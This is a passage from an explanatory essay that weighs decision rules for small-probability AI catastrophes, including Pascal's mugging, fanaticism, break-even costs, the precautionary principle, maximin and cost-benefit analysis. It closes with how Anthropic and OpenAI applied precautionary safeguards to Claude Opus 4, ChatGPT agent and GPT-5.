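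The commentary on Etzioni's article has a good answer to the comparison with Pascal. Its author argues that people wear seatbelts and buy insurance even though a car accident today or a house fire is much less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. However, this answer requires a fairly high probability, so it defends a more moderate argument than the one Etzioni attacked.

### Pascal's mugging

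The trouble with Pascal's wager arises with very large finite numbers as well as with infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, showed this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

Each extra arrow in this notation makes the number vastly bigger. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. The number in the threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, has one more arrow.

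The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the probability that the threat is true were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, the expected number of deaths would be practically the same as the number threatened. One standard way to formalise Occam's razor is to give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Someone who follows this rule is easy to exploit, because a very short description can specify a gigantic number, so the stranger can increase the number of threatened deaths much faster than the listener's probability falls.

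Yudkowsky presented this as an unsolved puzzle and wrote that he would rather question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money. One reader suggested that refusing was as likely to save lives as to end them, so the two possibilities would cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities would decide whether to pay.

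In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would return the next day with ten times the money at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal thinks repayment much less likely, because he doubts the man has that much.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return. The expected gain, in days, is:

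10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

The mugger's ordinary offers fail because Pascal doubts them more as the promised reward grows. Pascal loses once he commits to a probability and lets the mugger choose the prize afterwards. Etzioni had named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as someone who argues from tiny probabilities, but Bostrom wrote this dialogue, which is one of the best-known attacks on such reasoning.

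In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), the mugger appeals to research on human extinction instead of magic. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and the mugger cites an estimate that ten quadrillion people could live in that time. On those figures, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives in expectation. This reasoning does not apply to a catastrophe that people survive, because most of those future people could still be born.

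### Should a tiny probability ever decide?

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a big enough benefit is always better than a guaranteed modest benefit. More exactly, for any probability ε above zero and any value *v*, there is some larger value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than a guarantee of *v*.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts this view. Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic funds the research, even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

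Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why with a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% probability of working. This seems a good trade, so the man accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and keeps making similar offers. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and he dies that night.

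Each trade looked good, but together they lead to a terrible result. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. A "reckless" theory favours giving up something certain, however good, for a minute chance of something vast. A "timid" theory allows people to refuse a larger prize, no matter how much larger, because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

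Wilkinson adds that intuition is a poor guide to small probabilities. He cites studies in which many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk, and another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. For example, if there is a ceiling on how good the world can be, the value of helping someone today depends on how much happiness there was in ancient Egypt, because that affects how close the world already is to the ceiling.

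Other philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat them as zero whatever the stakes, because always choosing the highest expected value would, in some situations, very probably leave them needlessly poor and close to death. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so a policy they all follow has far more chances to succeed.

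Rethink Priorities gives a different reason for rounding down: evidence is usually too imprecise to support any particular probability for a very unlikely event.

Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a threshold for doing so. The French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 1777, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. He observed that a healthy 56-year-old man ignores his chance of dying within a day, which was about 1 in 10,000, and concluded that people may disregard anything no more likely than that. But the fact that people ignore a risk does not show that they are right to. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 in 10,000, so Buffon's rule would allow a government to ignore it, even though the expected loss is 80,000 lives.

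A fixed threshold also gives different answers depending on how someone divides up a risk. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking both ways adds about 8 in a million to the chance of a serious injury. That is far below Buffon's threshold, but a person who did it once a day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being seriously injured. Similarly, a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 36,500 a day, so a government that applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would never act.

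The philosopher Nicholas Smith avoids this problem by letting the threshold vary from one decision to another. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith argues only that people may ignore small probabilities, not that they must, so someone who paid the mugger would not be breaking Smith's rule.

Some arguments for fanaticism also have a weakness, because they rely on two principles that contradict each other when prizes have no upper limit. The first is that events on a distant planet should not affect decisions on Earth if nobody here can influence them. The second is that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of benefit, and a better chance of reaching some. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guide on utilitarianism.net, shows the contradiction with a pair of lotteries, one on each planet. Each is worse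 than the lottery it replaces, yet the combined prizes are exactly the same as before.

### When the loss has a limit

The stakes in both muggings are finite, so avoiding the puzzle requires more than a finite loss: the loss must have a limit that the person making the argument cannot raise at will. A catastrophe with survivors has such a limit, at least if only people now alive count, because it cannot kill more than about 8 billion of them. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of killing nearly all of them is an expected loss of less than one-millionth of a life.

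Beckstead and Thomas describe a version of recklessness for harms, in which a person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough number of additional years. A limit on the possible harm removes much of this difficulty, because the harm may never be large enough to justify such a trade. Someone can therefore agree with Wilkinson in principle and still refuse to spend much on preventing a one-in-a-trillion AI catastrophe.

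The useful question is then how high the probability has to be before a particular precaution is worth its cost. Let *p* be the yearly chance of the catastrophe without the precaution, *L* the loss, *r* the fraction by which the precaution cuts the chance, and *C* its yearly cost. The precaution prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L* each year, so it pays if:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the annual chance of a catastrophe. For a loss of $100 billion, the measure breaks even at a probability of 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2% a year. For a loss of $10 trillion, it breaks even at 0.02% a year. At the earlier figure of $10 million per life, $10 trillion is the value of 1 million lives, and $8 quadrillion is the value of 800 million.

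| Yearly cost of a measure that halves the chance | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $8 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| $100 billion | Never pays | 1 in 50 | 1 in 40,000 |

None of these break-even probabilities is zero, so a non-zero chance of catastrophe is never enough by itself to justify a measure. But some are so low that even sceptical forecasters' estimates exceed them. The superforecasters' 1 in 10,000 chance of at least 800 million deaths is about 1 in 80,000 a year if spread evenly over about eight years. That is 50 times the break-even probability for the $1 billion measure, which would be worth its cost even if it cut the chance by only a little more than 1%. The same forecast would not justify the $100 billion measure.

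The case for acting is weaker if the measure is less effective or the catastrophe is smaller. If the $1 billion measure cut the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 1% instead of half, the break-even probability would rise from 0.02% to 1% a year. With the same 1% reduction and a loss of $100 billion, it would rise to 100%.

A measure can pass this test and still be a poor use of money. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that one malaria charity prevents a child's death for every $3,710 it receives. At that price, $1 billion would prevent about 270,000 deaths, though no charity could be sure of spending that much equally well. A measure that halved the chance of a catastrophe with 1 million deaths would save as many lives in expectation if that chance were about 54% a year. For a catastrophe with 800 million deaths, the chance would need to be only about 0.07% a year. The comparison therefore favours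 AI precautions mainly when the possible death toll is very large.

The cost *C* has to include lost benefits as well as public spending. If a restriction delayed new medicines, the resulting deaths would count toward *C*. If a precaution made a catastrophe more likely, for example by driving development to less careful companies, *r* would be negative and no probability of catastrophe would justify the precaution.

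### The chance of harm and the chance of preventing it

Overlooking *r* also leads to a misunderstanding about Pascal's mugging. A catastrophe can be fairly likely even if any one person has almost no chance of preventing it. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell whether a donation to AI safety research had a 1 in 10¹⁵ or a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of succeeding, and a high estimate of the danger does not address that doubt.

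*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers it with a comparison by Rob Wiblin. He estimated that one campaign volunteer has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of swinging a US presidential election, but he had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning simply because it combined a low probability with a high payoff.

The comparison shows that a small chance of making a difference is not absurd in itself. But an estimate for an election can use past vote totals and the number of campaigners. A reader commenting on the response asked for similarly credible evidence that people could change what advanced AI does. The author listed donations, meetings with governments and some theoretical discoveries, but conceded that none of these yet showed how to make such a system safe.

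This doubt is weaker for some of the lesser catastrophes. A health agency can measure how quickly it detects an outbreak, and a water company can practise running its pumps by hand, whereas nobody can test a method for controlling a superintelligent system that does not exist. Governments also act on a much larger scale than one donor. For such measures *r* is uncertain, but there is no reason to think it is anywhere near 1 in 10¹⁵.

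### Bengio's reply and its price

Bengio rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction, and Bengio writes that "Probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory." He adds that the losses need not be infinite, because AI could do great damage short of extinction. Ordinary decision theory can handle a real probability of a limited but unacceptable loss.

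The reply is sound but limited. An online guide entry, also called *Pascal's mugging*, likewise notes that people sometimes misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever its probability. A 5% chance of disaster would be an excellent reason to change an aircraft's design, and doing so would not be fanatical.

A sceptic can fairly object that Bengio has changed the argument. "Above zero" was appealing because nobody had to defend a number, but a case that depends on 5% is open to all the doubts about whether such estimates mean anything. Bengio concedes that expert polls are not enough to drive policy on their own, though the essay treats them as an important signal. The survey figure is also for harm on the scale of extinction, so it does not directly give the chance of a lesser catastrophe.

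The guide entry presents the case for reducing existential risk as no different in kind from everyday arguments such as the case for voting, so its author would not see this as a defeat. Such an argument has to be judged on evidence, cost and effectiveness, but it can still succeed.

The argument can also succeed without an accurate estimate. To defend the $1 billion measure against a $10 trillion loss, a supporter only has to show that the yearly chance of the loss is probably above 0.02% and that the measure would roughly halve it. An opponent has to dispute one of those claims, and it may be easier to argue that the measure would not work than that the danger is so small. A slowdown that cost $1 trillion a year and halved the chance of the same loss would be justified only if that chance were above 20% a year, which is much harder to show.

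## Choosing without probabilities: precaution, worst cases and their costs

A break-even probability does not help a government that cannot tell whether the real probability is above or below it. Some philosophers and lawyers have therefore looked for rules that work under deep uncertainty. The best known are the precautionary principle and maximin.

### The three parts of a precautionary rule

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before the harm is scientifically certain. Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) traces the principle's first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea used it to regulate pollutants. The paper builds on the work of the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three parts in every version. A damage condition names the harm,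 a knowledge condition sets how much people must know about its causes, and a remedy sets out what they should do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two prominent versions of the precautionary principle. Governments adopted one at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the other at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The last row of the table is an invented rule for AI with the same structure.

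| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Scientists are not fully certain | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Scientists have not fully established cause and effect | Take precautions, of no stated kind |
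| Example for AI | More than 1 million deaths | Credible evidence that a model could help an attacker | Test the model before release and limit access to it |

As Turner and Hartzell point out, a government could obey the Rio version without taking any precautions, provided it never gave scientific uncertainty as its excuse. The Wingspread version calls for action but doesn't specify who has to act or how. With AI, the possible precautions differ enormously in cost. They could include not building a model at all, removing a dangerous ability from it, stockpiling vaccines in case somebody misuses it, or setting up a fund to compensate victims.

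The knowledge condition makes the biggest difference. Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe calls for precautions, and objected that it defeats itself because the precautions might also lead to catastrophe. A government that followed this rule would have to both ban and allow an AI model that might either cause a pandemic or help stop one.

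A stricter rule requires credible evidence. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, first asks whether there are good grounds to think the harm is a real possibility, regardless of its size. If there are, the worse the harm would be, the less further evidence a government needs before it acts. Hopster gives the example of the fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health, which fails the first test because it has no credible scientific basis, even though the feared harm is enormous.

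An AI system that destroys cities by exploiting an undiscovered law of physics would fail the test. An AI-assisted biological attack has a much stronger case for passing, because people have already asked AI models for dangerous help, and models have greatly improved novices' answers to written questions about virology.

It is hard to say exactly where to set the bar. A very low bar would let almost any fantasy pass, but Turner and Hartzell warn that a very high one would make the principle impossible to apply when the science is uncertain, which is when its supporters want to use it.

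The Wingspread group also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. An AI company could meet this burden by providing evidence of safety that reaches an agreed standard. It need not prove its model perfectly safe, which would be impossible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one advantage is that the company then has a reason to study the dangers. If it could sell the model until somebody else proved it harmful, it might prefer not to study them.

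### When the worst case should decide

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, requires a ranking of the outcomes but no probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an illustration by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. A person who picks option A either gets $100 or is shot, and a person who picks option B gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person following maximin chooses B, which seems wise if the odds are unknown. If the chance of being shot were known to be only 1 in 10 million, A might seem better.

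Gardiner does not recommend maximin for every decision. In 2006, building on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable under four conditions:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

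A catastrophe that killed a million people would clearly meet the third condition, and AI at least arguably meets the first and fourth. The second is the hardest to meet. Gardiner thought that climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein replies that higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment, which people care about a great deal. He adds that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income.

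If people care little about what they give up, maximin hardly needs defending. Anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability, but real disputes are about precautions that cost far more. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. That would allow maximin even when it means giving up large gains. But governments accept some deaths in return for benefits, for example when they set speed limits, so supporters of this view have to explain where such trade-offs should stop.

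Some philosophers doubt that precaution has one central rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) responds to Gardiner by citing several precautionary practices from navigation, and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

### A choice between fast and slow rollout

A simple example shows how maximin differs from a calculation of expected value. A government must choose between a fast and a slow rollout of AI without knowing whether AI will be benign. The numbers are invented and represent benefit and harm to society.

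| | AI is benign | AI is not benign | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rollout | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Slow rollout | +60 | −100 | −100 |

Under maximin, the government chooses slow rollout, because a loss of 100 is better than a loss of 1,000. To calculate expected values, it also needs *p*, the chance that AI is not benign:

Fast: 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

Slow: 60 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 60 − 160*p*

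Slow rollout has the higher expected value if 940*p* is more than 40, which means *p* is above about 4.3%. Below that, the two methods give different answers. Even if *p* were one in a million, a government following maximin would choose slow rollout and give up almost 40 units in expectation.

Economists have objected that only an infinitely cautious person would do this. Sunstein thinks the objection is mistaken because it assumes that people know the probabilities. If nobody knows whether *p* is one in a million or one in two, choosing a slow rollout does not show extreme caution.

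Sunstein thinks such complete ignorance is rare, and a rough range for *p* is often enough to decide. If the government is confident that *p* is between 5% and 20%, slow rollout has the higher expected value throughout the range. If the range is 0.1% to 3%, fast rollout does. Only a range that includes 4.3%, such as 1% to 10%, leaves the choice open.

Other rules that need no evidence about probabilities also favour slow rollout here. Under minimax regret, people compare each result with the best they could have achieved in the same circumstances, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Fast rollout could fall short by as much as 900, and slow rollout by at most 40. People might instead treat both possibilities as equally likely, which gives fast rollout an expected value of −450 and slow rollout −20. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal odds arbitrary, since someone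 who doesn't know the odds has no more reason to choose 50% than 5%.

### When delay has its own worst case

So far, the example assumes that slow rollout can't lead to disaster. Now suppose there might be a pandemic that AI would prevent, but only if the rollout were fast. Without AI, the pandemic would cause a loss of 1,100.

| | AI is benign, no such pandemic | AI is not benign | AI is benign and could prevent the pandemic | Worst case |
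|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rollout | +100 | −1,000 | +100 | −1,000 |
| Slow rollout | +60 | −100 | −1,100 | −1,100 |

The maximin choice is now fast rollout, although AI is no safer than before. Maximin ignores probabilities, so even a one-in-a-million chance of such a pandemic would change the choice. Lowering the loss from 1,100 to 999 would change it back.

Minimax regret now favours fast rollout too, as does treating the possibilities as equally likely, since there are now three instead of two. So whichever of these rules the government uses, it still has to decide which disasters to include in the table.

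Expected value is much less sensitive to an unlikely pandemic. If *q* is the chance of the pandemic, slow rollout is better when:

*p* > (40 + 1,160*q*) ÷ 940

With a one-in-a-million chance of the pandemic, the threshold for *p* is still about 4.3%. With a 1% chance, it rises to about 5.5%.

The pandemic illustrates one of Sunstein's main objections to maximin, that precautions can create new risks. He also objects that precautions can mean losing enormous benefits, which he calls "miracles". If fast rollout of benign AI were worth 10,000 instead of 100 in the first table, slow rollout would still be the maximin choice, but it would have the higher expected value only if *p* were above about 92%.

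Precautions can also cost too much. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser dangers that are quite likely. The society can remove any of them, but only at a high price. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on one possible catastrophe and have nothing left for a very serious danger with a 90% chance of happening.

Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and the safer option gives up little. Officials can often judge roughly whether these conditions hold without probabilities. The first table fits them fairly well, since slow rollout gives up at most 40 to avoid a possible extra loss of 900. When the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more evidence would be unwise, Sunstein supports strong protective measures,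 even if some prove unnecessary.

### The case for cost-benefit analysis

*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), written for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that US agencies should use cost-benefit analysis instead of the precautionary principle, even for disasters that could kill tens of millions of people. Agencies would estimate the probability of each outcome, however roughly, and compare a policy's expected costs and benefits.

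Phillips-Robins rejects deep uncertainty as a useful idea for policymakers, because every decision, including a decision to do nothing about a danger, implies a view of the odds. Someone who takes the New York subway to work may refuse to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on it, but they presumably think the chance is very low.

This is a good argument against pretending to have no opinion, but it does not make the opinion well founded. A government that chose slow rollout in the first table to maximise expected value would have to believe *p* was above 4.3%, but the choice would not show whether it believed 5% or 90%, or whether it had any evidence. As Sunstein notes, one could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strange noises, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty.

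A stronger argument against maximin is that it can require too much caution. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001% chance that trials have missed a serious danger to the millions who would take it. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug. But if the danger would harm 5 million people, the expected number harmed is only 50.

Maximin can also fail to guide a choice, because policies often reduce the chance of the worst case without removing it. This problem doesn't arise in the rollout example, which assumes that slow rollout cannot lead to a loss of 1,000. If slow rollout could lead to that loss, even with a much smaller chance than fast rollout, both options would have the same worst case and maximin could not rank them. Expected value could rank them with even a rough estimate of the two chances.

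Supporters of precaution often reply that only plausible dangers should count. Phillips-Robins answers that setting a standard of plausibility requires probabilities, and that anyone who has those might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis. That goes a little too far, because a regulator may have good reason to think a danger is real, such as a known mechanism or an earlier accident, without being able to put a useful number on it. Hopster would use cost-benefit analysis when the evidence is clear, and precaution when the evidence is unclear but substantial harm is a real possibility.

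Phillips-Robins accepts that the numbers can be misleading, partly because a few extreme events may account for most of the harm. A bell curve can greatly underestimate extremes. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, but the expected maximum on a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 16%. An analyst who assumed a bell curve for pandemics could make the expected number of deaths far too low.

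Very small probabilities of enormous losses can also dominate the result, as in Pascal's mugging. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to justify policies based on them in words as well as numbers. An official who relied on a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster would have to explain why the danger was believable and how the policy would reduce it.

### How defenders of precaution reply

Many defenders of precaution accept that precautions have their own costs and dangers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportionate. A rule that recommends a precaution must not also count against it, and among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the least costly.

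In the pandemic example, if possibility alone were enough evidence, the same rule would support a slow rollout because of the danger from AI and oppose it because of the danger from the pandemic. Steel would make the evidence requirement just strict enough to avoid such contradictions. If there were credible evidence that AI could do great harm but only speculation about the pandemic, the rule would favour a slow rollout. If there were credible evidence of both dangers, the government would need a different precaution, such as giving vaccine researchers early access to AI and limiting its use by everyone else.

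This approach applies the same standard of evidence to the dangers of acting and of waiting. That largely answers Sunstein's older criticism that precaution leads to paralysis, which is strongest against a rule triggered by any risk at all. One danger may still turn out to be greater than the other. The encyclopedia cites historical studies in which the harms of regulating and of not regulating were typically unequal.

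Steel also argues that governments have more often acted too late than too early. Asbestos is a familiar case of delay. When he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only mild, easily reversed measures, such as a warning label on products with the sweetener saccharin. This is useful evidence about past regulation, but it may understate the harm caution does, since deaths that occurred because a company never developed a cure can't be counted as illnesses from asbestos can.

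Reversibility is another reason for caution, because an option that people can later abandon is worth more if they expect to learn more. Suppose a short delay would lower each outcome in the first table by 10 units but reveal whether AI was benign, and the government would then choose the better rollout. The result would be +90 if AI were benign and −110 if it were not. Delay would then be better than immediate fast rollout if *p* were above about 1.1%, much lower than the 4.3% needed to justify slow rollout from the start.

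The advantage disappears if people learn nothing during the delay. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. For example, greenhouse gases accumulate while governments hesitate, and they stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

Another problem is that some precise versions of the principle conflict with other rules of rational choice, as the philosopher Martin Peterson proved in 2006. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the proofs to cases where people cannot compare all the probabilities or values.

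One version treats two options as equally acceptable if they are equally likely to lead to catastrophe. Suppose two rollout plans each have a 1% chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to produce a cure for cancer. This version still treats the plans as equally acceptable, although the better chance of a cure is an obvious reason to choose that plan. A defender could let such benefits break ties, but Stewart proves that a second version, without the rule about ties, also has conflicts. These results count against particular formulas more than against looser guidelines that leave room for judgement.

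### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Even a proportionate response to the risk of catastrophe takes attention and money. Critics of warnings about AI often argue that this leaves less of both for people whom AI already harms through misinformation, biased decisions or loss of privacy.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, made this case on the day AI leaders published their statement about extinction. They argued that people using AI could cause any feared harm long before a rogue system could, and that regulations proposed by AI companies might increase those companies' power. They wanted governments to start with urgent problems they could already reduce. But they endorsed the precautionary principle for dangers that have not yet appeared, so their objection counts much less against preparing for misuse than against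 making extinction the priority.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies focus discussion on future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

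They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the rise than fear of extinction. Technology executives were prominent in policy debates about AI, but executives in other industries had often been prominent in debates about theirs, and had usually played down the risks. In 2024, California's governor signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

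The veto is weaker evidence now that California has enacted SB 53, though a state can regulate both kinds of harm. One member of the team also worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, so the team was not neutral. The paper does accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with present harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

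Experimental evidence also counts against the simplest form of the argument. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that people who encountered stories about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This may not hold for institutions, because a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them if it wants to investigate both biased hiring software and biological risks.

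### Whether safety work could make failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that efforts to make AI safer could lead to a bigger disaster. They begin with a rock climber who is four feet up and certain to fall. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a likely death.

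They apply the same reasoning to AI. In their main example, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Their argument has four premises:

1. A failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

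If all four premises are true, people should not do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this more as a puzzle than as practical advice, since anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject a premise.

The first is the obvious one to reject. Suppose that, without safety work, an early failure is certain to kill 10,000 people, while with safety work any failure would come later and kill 1 million. If the later failure were also certain, safety work would multiply expected deaths by 100. But if safety work gave a better than 99% chance of avoiding failure altogether, expected deaths would be below 10,000.

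Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety work could become reliable enough. It depends on fallible programmers, regulators and equipment, and it has to succeed every time, while almost any powerful system acting at random can do damage. AI could also strengthen defences, but if attack and defence remained evenly matched, attackers would sometimes gain a temporary advantage, and the damage would be worse the more powerful the systems were by then.

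The argument also depends on the first failure ending AI development, as a fall ends a climb. Development might continue even after a disaster that killed 10,000 people. If a more powerful system later failed anyway, leaving out safety work would have added 10,000 deaths without preventing any.

The authors recognise this problem and give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If nobody can protect the town or the city, people should still save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that the later AI disasters may not be inevitable. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, and an early AI disaster might similarly lead people to prevent a larger one. The case against safety work therefore depends heavily on how much people would learn from the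 early disaster, and the authors doubt that people would learn fast enough to keep up with AI.

Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures that limit harm, such as antivirals against a known virus, unless the measures encourage companies to build more powerful AI. Vaccine stockpiles and manual controls for water pumps seem unlikely to do that. Their argument is stronger against work that makes AI systems seem safe enough to attract more investment, since the extra money could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

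## The bar that companies and lawmakers have set

AI companies and lawmakers have had to decide how to handle AI risk while philosophers still disagree on a rule for precaution. Several of their decisions since 2025 show how much evidence of danger they want before they act, and what they are willing to give up.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, even though it did not know whether the model was dangerous enough to need them.

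Anthropic manages catastrophic risk under a set of voluntary rules, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy included a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use such a weapon, and it then needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Under the version in force that month, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so doubt about whether it had reached the threshold was a reason to apply ASL-3.

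Anthropic presented its evidence in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it fundamentally different from anything they had tried. But such tests take longer to interpret as a model approaches the threshold, and the company was still studying the results at launch. It wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

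This is a higher bar than "any probability above zero". Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time. Nobody could prove that it was harmless either, but Anthropic released it without ASL-3 because its test results had improved more modestly and were not close to the threshold.

The most important safeguard was a set of separate AI models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers, and blocked a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people to report ways around these filters, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. More than 100 security controls protected Opus 4's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would make them slow to steal and give the company more chance to notice.

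Anthropic expected "only moderate" extra computing costs and accepted that the filters would sometimes block harmless questions. It could remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

A precaution that costs far less than the harm it would prevent can be worth taking even if that harm is unlikely. Righetti put the extra harm from AI that can coach novices in making viruses at about $100 billion a year. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one company's safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent 1% of that harm, or $1 billion. The safeguards would be worth their cost if the chance that the company's model had such abilities was above 5%.

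### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is rated "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product with this rating, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, uses almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model.

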